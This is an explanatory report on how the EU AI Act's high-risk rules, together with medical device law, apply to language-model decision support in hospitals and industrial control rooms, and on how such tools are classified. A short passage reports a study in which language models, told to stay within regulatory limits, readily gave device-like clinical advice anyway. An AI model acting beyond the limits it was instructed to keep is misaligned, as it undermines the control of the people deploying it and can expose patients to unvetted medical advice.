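# The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for medical and industrial-safety AI, and how they apply to decision support built on large language models

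## What the Act regulates, which laws it joins, and when the duties start

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it, and the European Parliament and the Council of national governments adopted it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk. The Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring. The Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Chatbots and a few other kinds of system must disclose that they are AI or label what they produce. Other systems have almost no obligations under the Act. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats an estimate from the drafting stage that these make up 85% of AI systems.

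Software that helps a doctor choose a drug, or a plant operator respond to an alarm, can fall into the Act's high-risk class. The duties for that class are hard to follow without knowing the much older body of law they build on, which already governs lifts, toys and pacemakers.

### How EU product safety law works

Since 2008, many EU product laws have followed a common template, the New Legislative Framework. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as a set of reference provisions that legislators carry over into each sector's act, including the rules on who assesses a product and how. Gas boiler makers and heart monitor makers therefore go through similar steps.

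Each sector's law begins with essential requirements, which are results the product must achieve, such as protecting the user from electric shock. They contain little engineering detail. Guidance from the MDCG (2021), the EU's coordination group of national medical device authorities, explains that the detail is in harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. Using the standards is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A maker who does not follow the standard must show by other means that the product meets those requirements.

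Before selling the product, the maker must show that it meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The maker compiles a technical file (design, risk analysis, test results) and, for simpler products, usually judges the evidence in-house. Riskier products require a notified body, an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, which can then be sold throughout the EU. The CE mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, not a government seal of approval. National market surveillance authorities can later test that statement and order the product off the market. The European Commission's *'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) is the general handbook on this process, from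 essential requirements to market surveillance.

Much of this depends on the standards existing. Without them, the requirements are still binding, but nobody can say with much confidence how to meet them, which explains most of the Act's recent history.

### What the Act adds, and to whom

Medical device law already covered software before the AI Act. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, further rules were needed because some risks are specific to AI: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties, and a lack of transparency. The Act addresses those risks with essential requirements on matters such as data, record-keeping and human oversight, which apply in addition to the sector's own requirements. For a medical device, the AI requirements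 are added to the assessment that device law already demands, so the maker goes through a single procedure.

Who has which duties under the Act depends on its definitions. *Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because recommendations count as outputs, a decision-support tool can meet this definition even if a human makes the final choice.

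A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is a person or organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI system under its own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, such as a patient typing symptoms into a chatbot at home.

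A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. Large language models are the usual example. The European Commission explains that such a model becomes an AI system only once it has further components, such as a user interface. A single product may therefore have two providers with different duties, one responsible for the model and the other for the system that contains it.

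A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales material. Claims in a brochure can therefore help determine which law applies.

### The routes into the high-risk class

Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, an AI system becomes high-risk, and therefore subject to the high-risk duties, through one of two annexes to the Act. Broadly, the Annex I route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law governing that product requires an outside body to assess it. The Annex III route covers AI for specific uses listed by the legislators.

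Annex I has two sections that work very differently. Section A lists eleven laws that follow the common template, according to *Annex I*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Two of them govern medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR, number 2017/745) covers most devices, while the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, number 2017/746) covers tests on samples such as blood. Section A also includes the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in industrial plants. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under these laws.

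Section B contains nine laws, mostly on transport, including aviation, cars, ships and railways. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by these laws. Its requirements apply only once the EU writes them into the sector's own rules, so manufacturers deal with their usual authority and follow their usual rules. Machinery law moved from Section A to Section B in 2026.

Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, rather than product categories. Most concern decisions about people, such as hiring or credit scoring. Two entries in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* matter for clinics and industrial plants. One covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other includes systems for triaging emergency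 patients, which means deciding who needs care first.

### When the duties start

The Act's duties start in stages, and the 2026 amendment pushed back the stages that matter most here.

| Duties | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged (2 August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025) |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
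| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for general-purpose models already apply, but suppliers to hospitals and plants do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. The 2028 date applies to machinery indirectly, because the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and those must apply by 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. The provisions on notified bodies and conformity assessment kept their earlier dates. This is sensible, since member states need assessors in place before anyone needs an assessment, but it means the conformity assessment procedure formally applies while there are no high-risk systems to assess.

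The European Parliament and Council attribute the move to delays in producing the standards, and the guidance that might have stood in for them, and in setting up national authorities. Without a standard, a provider has no presumption of conformity to rely on, and a country without a working authority cannot designate notified bodies or supervise anyone. Article 6 also gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but in May 2026 it was still consulting on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

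In November 2025 the Commission proposed a different kind of postponement, under which the duties would start within six or twelve months of a Commission decision confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and Council both rejected this and wrote fixed dates into the law, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies therefore know their deadlines without waiting for the Commission to act. However, the duties will begin even if the standards and the Commission's supporting measures are not ready, though the amendment's preamble urges the Commission to have those measures in place "in due time". A provider would be unwise to plan on the standards arriving early, or on a second postponement.

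Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only bought itself more time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk AI in place. For medical software this seems mostly right, because the amendment rewrote parts of only two of the articles that set technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15), those on data and documentation. However, by 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that limit particular AI duties where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection, and it is unknown how much this will reduce the duties for medical devices. For industrial software the criticism is less convincing, because the amendment also moved machinery out of Section A and reworded the definition of a safety component.

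The duties can therefore start eight months earlier or later depending on which annex applies. If a system falls under both, the amendment requires its provider to follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, but the new timetable gives a date for each annex and no rule for choosing between them. Preparing for the earlier date, December 2027, is safer.

### How decision support with a language model works

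A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next fragment of a word from everything before it. On its own, the model continues text, so a product maker builds software around it to turn it into decision support. When a user opens a case, the software assembles one long text from the maker's standing instructions (what the task is, how to format the answer, what to refuse), the facts of the case, and usually some passages retrieved by a search of documents such as a hospital's prescribing guidelines or a plant's emergency procedures. The software sends this text to the model, often over an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's program use a service on another company's computers. The model generates an answer fragment by fragment. The software may check the answer's format or attach links to the retrieved passages,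 and then shows the result to a person, who decides what to do.

Several features of this arrangement fit poorly with a law written around finished, testable products. The first is open-ended input. An older dosing calculator took a weight, an age and a kidney value, and its maker could test the full range of each. A language model accepts any text, including misspelt notes, letters in other languages and alarm messages from equipment the maker has never seen, so testing can cover only a sample. Users can also ask for things outside the intended purpose, and the model will often answer.

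The output also varies, because the software normally picks each fragment of text partly at random. The same patient record can therefore produce different answers on different occasions. The maker can reduce the randomness, but a small change in wording may still change the advice. One accuracy figure from one test run is thus rather weak evidence of how such a product performs. This variability is a concrete form of the "unpredictable model behaviour" that the legislators had in mind.

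The most important component, the model, may belong to someone else. If it runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can update or retire it, and the advice on the doctor's screen may change even though the product maker has not changed any code. Conformity assessment presupposes a design that the maker can describe, test and then keep stable. A provider that depends on an outside model can promise this only as far as the supplier cooperates.

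Two invented products show how the rules apply in practice.

In **Example A**, a software company sells decision-support software for hospital emergency departments under its own brand. The software reads the patient's record, including notes, laboratory results and current medication, and proposes diagnoses and drug doses to the doctor, who can accept, change or ignore them. It uses another company's general-purpose language model over an API. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider of an AI system, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the hospital is a deployer.

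**Example B** is software for industrial control rooms, also built on a language model. A serious fault in a plant can set off many alarms within minutes, most of them resulting from one cause. The software reads the alarms, compares them with the plant's procedures, and recommends an action to the operator, such as closing a valve or reducing the load. It isn't connected to the controls, so its recommendations take effect only if the operator acts on them. The company that runs the plant is the deployer. The example doesn't specify the kind of plant because the answer may depend on it. For instance, Annex III mentions the supply of water and electricity, but not the manufacture of chemicals.

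## Deciding whether a language-model tool is a medical device, and of which class

The company behind Example A, the software that proposes diagnoses and drug doses to emergency doctors, first needs to determine whether its product is a medical device. If it is, the company must also determine which of four risk classes it belongs to, because a notified body must assess software in any class above the lowest. These answers largely determine whether the AI Act treats the product as high-risk.

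Fimea's *Software as a medical device*, from the Finnish medicines regulator, says that software almost always needs a case-by-case assessment, and that the manufacturer (roughly what the AI Act calls the provider) is responsible for it. Authorities can later disagree with the result. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's guide, advises writing down the reasoning even when the answer is "not a device".

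### The definition and the five steps

Under the MDR, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose in human beings, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. As in the AI Act, the intended purpose is what the manufacturer states, including in sales material. The MDR also counts what the manufacturer states in the clinical evaluation, its assessment of the clinical evidence. The definition does not include how people actually use the product.

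Makers and authorities apply this definition to software with the help of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), usually known by its number, MDCG 2019-11. It isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The group revised it in June 2025, adding examples and more on intended purpose, but the test itself stayed the same, as OpenRegulatory notes. It has five steps:

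1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, does it drive or influence a hardware device, or is it one of the products without a medical purpose that the MDR regulates anyway? If so, device law covers it by that route.
3. If not, does it do more with data than store, archive, transmit or losslessly compress it, or run a simple search?
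4. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own, as the MDR defines one?

If the answer at step 3, 4 or 5 is no, device law does not cover the product. Software that writes new text with a language model nearly always passes steps 1 and 3, so most disputes are about steps 4 and 5. Step 4 excludes software that only pools population data, or that offers scientific literature, medical atlases or generic treatment pathways.

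The risk of harm affects only a device's class, not any of the steps for deciding whether a product is a medical device. The MDR therefore covers a fairly harmless product with a medical purpose but not a dangerous product without one.

A device maker must also work out whether the MDR or the IVDR applies. If the software uses only data from tests on samples such as blood, the IVDR applies. If it also uses other data, the choice depends on which kind mainly determines the result. The Medical Device Coordination Group puts a score built on heart rate, breathing and blood pressure under the MDR even if a hospital can add laboratory results to it. Example A uses laboratory results alongside notes and medication, so the MDR is the better fit. A version that interpreted only blood tests would fall under the IVDR, which has its own classes.

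### Which functions count

The table applies the test to common uses of language models.

| Function | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing, e-mail | Not a device | No medical purpose |
| Literature search on a typed topic | Usually not a device | Serves no particular patient |
| Transcribing a consultation | Disputed, probably not a device | Close to plain communication |
| Drafting notes or summarising a record | Disputed | Selects what the doctor will read |
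| Triage from symptoms or clinical data | Usually a device | Assesses an individual patient |
| Differential diagnosis (listing possible causes) | Device | Supports diagnosis |
| Suggesting or calculating a dose | Device | Supports treatment |

The last two rows are well supported. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, a tool is a device if it combines general medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment for that patient. This fairly describes a language model that receives a patient record and passages from a prescribing guideline.

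The exemption for "simple search" is narrower than the table suggests. It covers matching records against search criteria, as a library catalogue does. The group does not exempt a search that uses natural language processing and contributes to a medical purpose. A chatbot that finds papers on sepsis is probably still a library tool, but it is hard to say the same of one that reads a patient's kidney values and then brings up the relevant dosing passage.

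Official texts differ on when triage software is a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's account of the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, reports that under the draft, a tool that ranks emergency patients without a clinical assessment becomes a likely medical device once it adds clinical guidance for individual patients. However, the Medical Device Coordination Group already treats a laboratory module as a device if it assesses how critical tests are and reorders them using patient data. The maker of a triage tool that ranks people on clinical data should probably assume the tool is a device.

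The most active dispute is about "scribes", which turn a consultation into a clinical note, and summarisers, which condense a long record. Earlier writers were inclined to say that neither is a device, but Blatti (2025), in *When Are LLMs for Clinical Documentation Considered Medical Devices*, argues that both are. Blatti's first reason is that a language model generates new text, so it does more than store or transmit data. The second is that the MDR's notion of clinical benefit includes better management of patients, which the sellers of these tools promise. The third is that diagnosis begins when the doctor takes the patient's history. Blatti compares these tools to an MRI scanner, which doesn't make a diagnosis either but is a device because it supplies information for one.

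The comparison with the scanner works well for summarisers, because a doctor may never consider an old diagnosis that the summary leaves out. It is too broad for plain transcription. If every tool that carried information into a diagnosis had a diagnostic purpose, electronic health records would be devices, yet the Medical Device Coordination Group excludes record systems that only replace paper files, as well as general speech-to-text systems used for communication. A more workable distinction is between software that writes down what people said and software that selects or interprets it. The maker's claims matter too. A tool advertised as one that "highlights the findings that matter" is more likely to count as a device than one advertised as one that "saves typing".

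Error rates often come up in this dispute but cannot settle it, because harm is not a test of device status. Blatti cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 450 clinical notes written by language models. Of the notes' 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained invented material, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The notes also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Hospitals have good reason to care about these figures.

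### Rule 11 and the four classes

The MDR's classes run from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 in Annex VIII usually determines the class of software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital parameters, such as breathing, whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

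Little medical device software falls into class I. The Medical Device Coordination Group's examples are an app that calculates fertile days and one that turns chosen symbols into speech for people with communication disorders. Software that advises clinicians about patients will almost always be in class IIa or higher.

The difficulty is in the words "may cause". Wrong advice about nearly any serious illness may kill somebody, so a literal reader would put most hospital decision support in class III. The group reads the rule more gently. A May 2025 draft of its revision reserves the higher classes for harm that is "reasonably likely" to follow from incorrect information. The guidance also has a table, adapted from the work of an international forum of device regulators, that takes into account how strongly the software steers the decision:

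| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The worked examples show how much the column can affect the class. Software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene mutation is in class IIa because it only informs the specialist, even though cancer is a critical disease. An app that analyses a heartbeat and guides the physician's diagnosis is in class IIb. Software that diagnoses acute stroke from images, for use in treatment decisions, is in class III.

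The group offers the table as an illustration, so a notified body could still hold a maker to the stricter wording of the rule. If more than one rule or sub-rule fits, the strictest applies, and a single risky function can therefore raise the class of the whole product. A maker can avoid this by splitting the product into separate modules, provided the boundaries are clear and the whole still works safely. (The Commission has proposed changes to the classification of software, which are not yet law.)

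### Classifying Example A

Example A is clearly a device because it processes an individual patient's data to recommend a diagnosis and a dose, and its maker sells it for that purpose.

The software's class is harder to determine. Many emergency patients are in a critical condition, which puts the software in the top row of the table. The maker would argue for class IIb on the grounds that the software only drives clinical management, because the doctor can reject every proposal. A notified body might reply that proposing one named diagnosis with one exact dose comes close to diagnosing and treating, especially if the doctor has two minutes to check it, which would mean class III. Class IIb seems the better reading of the guidance, but a prudent maker would ask a notified body early and budget for class III. Class IIa would require the maker to show that the software only informs the doctor,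 which is difficult for software that recommends a specific dose.

Fairly small changes would move it:

| Change to Example A | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It answers general questions from hospital guidelines and uses no patient data | Probably not a device |
| It lists treatment options for non-urgent cases, and a specialist chooses | Class IIa |
| Its sales page promises to diagnose strokes and select the treatment | Class III |
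| It sets the dose on an infusion pump by itself, guided by its own diagnosis | Class III, under Rule 22 on closed-loop systems |
| Its instructions add "for information only", and nothing else changes | Same class as before |

The change in the first row is harder to make than it looks, because a doctor can type a patient's details into any free-text box and the model will normally use them in its answer. To stay outside device law, the maker would have to stop the software from tailoring its advice to the patient, which a sentence in the instructions does not do.

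### A language-model tool with a certificate

At least one product of this kind has passed a conformity assessment under the MDR. VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) reports that a notified body certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb. VDE, a German technology association, helped develop the product, so its account is not independent. Prof. Valmed helps medical professionals diagnose patients and choose treatments. The user types a question, the software searches a database of validated medical sources, and the language model writes an answer with references. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* attributes the approval to the European Union, but notified bodies issue the certificates for devices like this one.

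The design probably helped, because the answers rest on a controlled collection of documents. The maker can trace each answer to its source, which makes the technical documentation easier to write. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues make this point in *Reaching the last mile?* (2026) and add that they know of no purely generative model that has been certified. The MDR doesn't forbid such a model, but its maker would have to show consistent safety and performance for outputs that nobody can list in advance.

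Prof. Valmed is an encouraging but incomplete precedent for Example A. It shows that a language model that advises on diagnosis and treatment can obtain a class IIb certificate. But as VDE describes it, Prof. Valmed answers professionals' questions, while Example A reads the record and proposes doses in emergencies, which raises more concerns for an assessor.

### How design choices move a patient chatbot

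Tools for patients raise the same questions with less room for error, since patients usually can't judge the advice. Marsfeldt and colleagues studied how the design of a patient chatbot affects its legal status. Their case was a chatbot for people who have gone home after a stroke. Its functions were answering health questions, monitoring recovery, and encouraging patients to follow their treatment. The case drew on the team's earlier work on a chatbot of this kind in the Czech Republic.

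Two researchers in human–computer interaction broke the design into ten questions, such as how directly a reply should guide the patient's behaviour. They listed several options for each question and assessed them under the MDR, data protection law and the AI Act. Four legal scholars then reviewed the assessments independently. The group repeated this three times until it agreed, and a stroke clinician checked whether the results were plausible.

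Context alone could change whether a tool counts as a medical device. Advice to take a daily walk is wellness advice when an app offers it to everyone, but it may count as therapy when a chatbot gives it to stroke survivors to help them recover movement. If a hospital hands out the chatbot at discharge as part of follow-up care, Marsfeldt and colleagues recommend assuming it is a device even if it gives only general information.

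The chatbot's role also matters. Explaining the common symptoms of a stroke is education, but telling users whether their own symptoms point to a stroke is a clinician's work. A chatbot that answers whether a patient may drink wine with stroke medication has to apply knowledge of drug interactions to that person's treatment, which generally puts it in class IIa or higher. Human review can help keep such a tool out of the higher classes, but cannot bring it below IIa.

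Small differences in wording can affect whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. Suppose a patient asks whether their anticoagulant (a drug against blood clots) is due in the morning. If the chatbot replies that the record lists noon, it is retrieving information. If it replies "no, at noon", it is correcting the patient's treatment, which supports treating it as a device. The legal risk of unprompted advice also varies, from low for a general tip about exercise to high for a reminder to take a particular drug because the user has high blood pressure.

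For monitoring, the researchers considered questionnaires in which patients report on their own health. A chatbot that collects the answers only for a research registry is not covered by the MDR. The researchers typically place a chatbot in class I if it forwards the answers to the patient's clinicians without interpreting them. This seems stricter than MDCG 2019-11, under which software that only stores and transmits data is not a device. A chatbot that suggests a diagnosis or treatment to the clinician is generally in class IIa, or in class IIb where suicide or another threat to life is involved. If it gives such suggestions directly to the patient, without clinical oversight, it may be in class III.

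Some of these questionnaires ask about thoughts of self-harm. A standard message with a crisis line's number generally doesn't make the chatbot a device, but an automatic alert to a clinician does, probably in class IIb, even if the chatbot was otherwise outside the MDR. A developer can therefore take on much heavier duties by adding the alert, but may face liability if it ignores the answers. The third function, encouragement, raised a separate problem, because a chatbot that exploits a patient's fear or guilt could fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems.

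These results are the considered opinions of a small group of experts. No authority or notified body ruled on the options, and Marsfeldt and colleagues warn that assessors may differ and that developers should not treat the paper as a blueprint for compliance. The paper is useful for showing makers where to expect disagreement.

### General chatbots that disclaim medical use

A general-purpose chatbot may tell users not to rely on it for medical advice and then explain what their blood results mean. Whether it is a medical device depends on how much legal effect the disclaimer has.

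The legal case for the maker is strong. In *Brain Products v BioSemi*, a case Blatti discusses, the Court of Justice held under the older device directive that use in a medical context is not enough to make software a medical device, and that the manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose. The MDR's preamble likewise excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in healthcare. The rule also has a practical reason. If use alone decided the matter, a word processor would become a device whenever a doctor used it to write a referral letter.

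Critics answer that the rule lets a company offer a medical function without accepting the duties that go with it. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) says that applications built on language models already make diagnoses and give clinical guidance to professionals and lay people. It calls on authorities to enforce the existing rules against unsafe products and to find a workable route to approval. *Emerging shadow health systems* objects that manufacturers can use disclaimers and product descriptions to avoid the MDR. It also notes that ChatGPT Health, a health-focused version of OpenAI's chatbot, was at first unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and suggests that providers expect regulatory trouble there. That is a reasonable guess, but data protection law could explain the delay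 just as well.

Some evidence suggests that instructions do not reliably keep a model from acting as a medical device. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, tested two popular models in a range of clinical scenarios. They instructed the models to stay within the guidance of the FDA, the US device regulator, on which decision support counts as a device, but both readily gave device-like advice. The models are now old and the American test differs from the European one, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current chatbot would act as a medical device under European rules.

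In Europe that gap matters only indirectly, because a product's legal status depends first on its purpose and only then on its behaviour. Marsfeldt and colleagues think that an occasional stray answer does not change a chatbot's status, but that authorities may reassess it if its answers repeatedly conflict with the stated purpose. On this view, a maker who knows its product regularly diagnoses people is in a weaker position than one who sees it happen occasionally.

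Many health chatbots also have names or descriptions that weaken their disclaimers. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators as of September 2024. The names or descriptions of 59% presented them as medical experts, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist". The researchers think that branding matters less than function, and that an "AI doctor" offering only general information may still be an educator. This is a little generous, since the MDR's definition of intended purpose includes promotional statements.

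In draft guidelines, the Commission takes a broader view of intended purpose under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke reports that the draft counts reasonably foreseeable uses as part of a system's intended purpose unless the provider explicitly excludes them across its documentation, advertising and terms of service. A provider could still disclaim medical use, but a disclaimer that appears only in the small print would not be enough. The draft is not binding and does not interpret the MDR.

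Under current law, the maker of a general assistant that it never promotes for health can probably rely on a disclaimer to keep the assistant from counting as a medical device, however many medical questions it answers. A disclaimer probably isn't enough for a product sold as a health companion that reads users' records and tells them what to do about their results.

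## Deciding whether a health tool is high-risk

Example A is a device in class IIb or III, so its software is high-risk under the AI Act. The harder cases are tools in the lowest device class, tools that a hospital builds for its own use, and tools that may not be devices but whose use is listed in Annex III. A tool that is not high-risk under the product route in Article 6(1) can still be high-risk under Annex III, so a provider has to check both.

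### The product route

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by an Annex I law, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require a third-party assessment of the product.

Stand-alone medical software meets the first condition because it is itself a device. In its draft classification guidelines of 19 May 2026, the European Commission treats an AI system as a product in its own right if the provider markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a sector law regulates it directly. This holds whether customers receive it as an update, an add-on or a remote service. Only AI inside another device has to be tested against the definition of a safety component, which the 2026 amendment changed. Suppose an infusion pump has two language-model functions. One warns the nurse about a dangerous flow rate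 and is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. The other writes billing entries and is probably not a safety component, even though a notified body must assess the pump itself.

For the second condition, makers can use a table in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), which practitioners usually cite as MDCG 2025-6. The EU's AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, endorsed it too, under the number AIB 2025-1. It isn't binding. In substance, the table runs as follows:

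| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses) | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
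| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Devices a health institution makes for itself (Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR) | No | No |

Most decision support belongs in the third row, because software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. The second row can also apply to software, since a class I app may have a measuring function. The notified body then checks only that function, but the AI system is still high-risk according to the table.

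A device's class determines whether its maker needs a notified body, and the need for a notified body determines whether the device is high-risk under the AI Act. High-risk status does not in turn raise the device's class. If it did, a class IIa tool that poses fairly little medical risk would move up merely for containing AI, and its maker would have to produce clinical evidence out of proportion to that risk. High-risk status has no grades, so an app that lists treatment options for non-urgent cases has the same status as software that diagnoses strokes. The Medical Device Coordination Group adds that the Act's bans and transparency duties apply to devices of every class. Even a class I chatbot must therefore let users know that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

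Osborne Clarke contradicts the table on ordinary class I software, writing that its maker cannot use self-certification to argue that the product is not high-risk. This seems to come from a passage in the draft guidelines about toys and machinery. The laws on those products let makers of certain products skip the outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. The European Commission still counts these products as high-risk, because a maker's choice of procedure should not determine whether a product is high-risk. But the MDR lets makers of ordinary class I devices assess themselves without any such condition, as Osborne Clarke points out. The Commission's reasoning therefore doesn't apply to them, and the table is probably right.

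The last row depends on Article 5(5) of the MDR, which lets a hospital make devices for its own patients without a notified body only if it meets all of these conditions. The hospital may not make the devices on an industrial scale or pass them to another legal entity, and they must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements. It must also have a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, and justify in its records why no equivalent product on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

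### The health uses in Annex III

Whether a tool falls under Annex III depends only on the use its provider intends, so it doesn't have to be a medical device. One entry covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. Another covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A third covers classifying emergency calls, dispatching first responders or setting their priority, and triaging emergency patients.

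The European Commission's *Essential Services* page collects the draft's examples for these entries, including the following:

| Area | High-risk | Outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Helping a call-taker judge how severe the emergency is | Transcribing a poor-quality call |
| Emergency departments | Ranking patients by priority | Estimating recovery times to plan the use of beds |
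| Public healthcare | Inviting people to a screening after evaluating their eligibility | Finding people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it |
| Health insurance | Assessing an applicant's risk or setting a premium | Checking whether a claim is valid |

The two call examples in the table are more similar than they look. A tool that helps grade a call by listening for keywords that suggest a medical emergency is high-risk, but one that picks out relevant keywords from a panicked caller's speech, so that the call-taker doesn't have to ask again, falls outside the entry. The Commission distinguishes them by whether the tool evaluates the call, but a transcript that puts "chest pain" in bold already does this to a small degree.

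The Commission's example of ranking patients in an emergency department is limited to a tool that ranks them without any clinical assessment. It's hard to see what such a tool would use other than arrival times or something similarly crude. A tool that ranks patients on clinical data is usually a medical device, so many triage tools will be high-risk through the product route.

The biometrics entry in Annex III may cover some clinical software. Osborne Clarke points to an example in the Commission's draft in which a system records how patients walk, infers health data and sorts the patients by early or advanced stage of disease. The Commission counts this as biometric categorisation by a sensitive attribute, and therefore as high-risk. It also treats heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric data, so on this reading quite a lot of cardiology software could fall under the entry, though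 a language model that reads only typed notes would not.

For Annex III, the European Commission says that having a human decision-maker does not take a product out of the high-risk class, because human involvement does not change what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The Commission also assesses several modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions. A module can stay out of the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the decision.

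### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that performs only a minor task. One of four conditions is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of a completed human activity, for example by polishing a text that somebody has already written.
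- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing, searching or translating documents.

The exemption does not apply to the product route, so the maker of a class IIa device cannot use it, even if the software performs only a minor task. The provider doesn't have to show separately that the system is harmless, but the European Commission interprets the four conditions narrowly.

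Providers of language-model tools will mostly want to rely on the condition for preparatory tasks. Under the draft, giving the decision-maker general information can count as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation on the case cannot. The draft gives two examples of chatbots for officials who decide on healthcare or care benefits. One that supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case is high-risk because its answers influence the decision.

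The Commission would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for such an official, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This seems generous, because the tool helps little if the official goes back to the reports, and otherwise the official is relying on the model's selection, as a doctor does with a clinical summary.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, which the European Commission says can include their health. The draft exempts a tool that only shows rescuers where casualties are and what their body temperature is, because it does not evaluate who needs help first. If a language model added "probably in shock" next to the temperature, the tool would be evaluating the casualty and would very likely lose the exemption.

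The provider alone decides whether the exemption applies, but must document the decision before the system goes on the market or into service, and register the system in an EU database. The record should cover the intended purpose, the Annex III entry concerned, the condition the provider relies on, and why the system does no profiling. A hospital can look up the registration before it buys. Market surveillance authorities can ask for the record, reclassify the system, and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the high-risk duties. Legislators aimed to make registration cheaper with the 2026 amendment.

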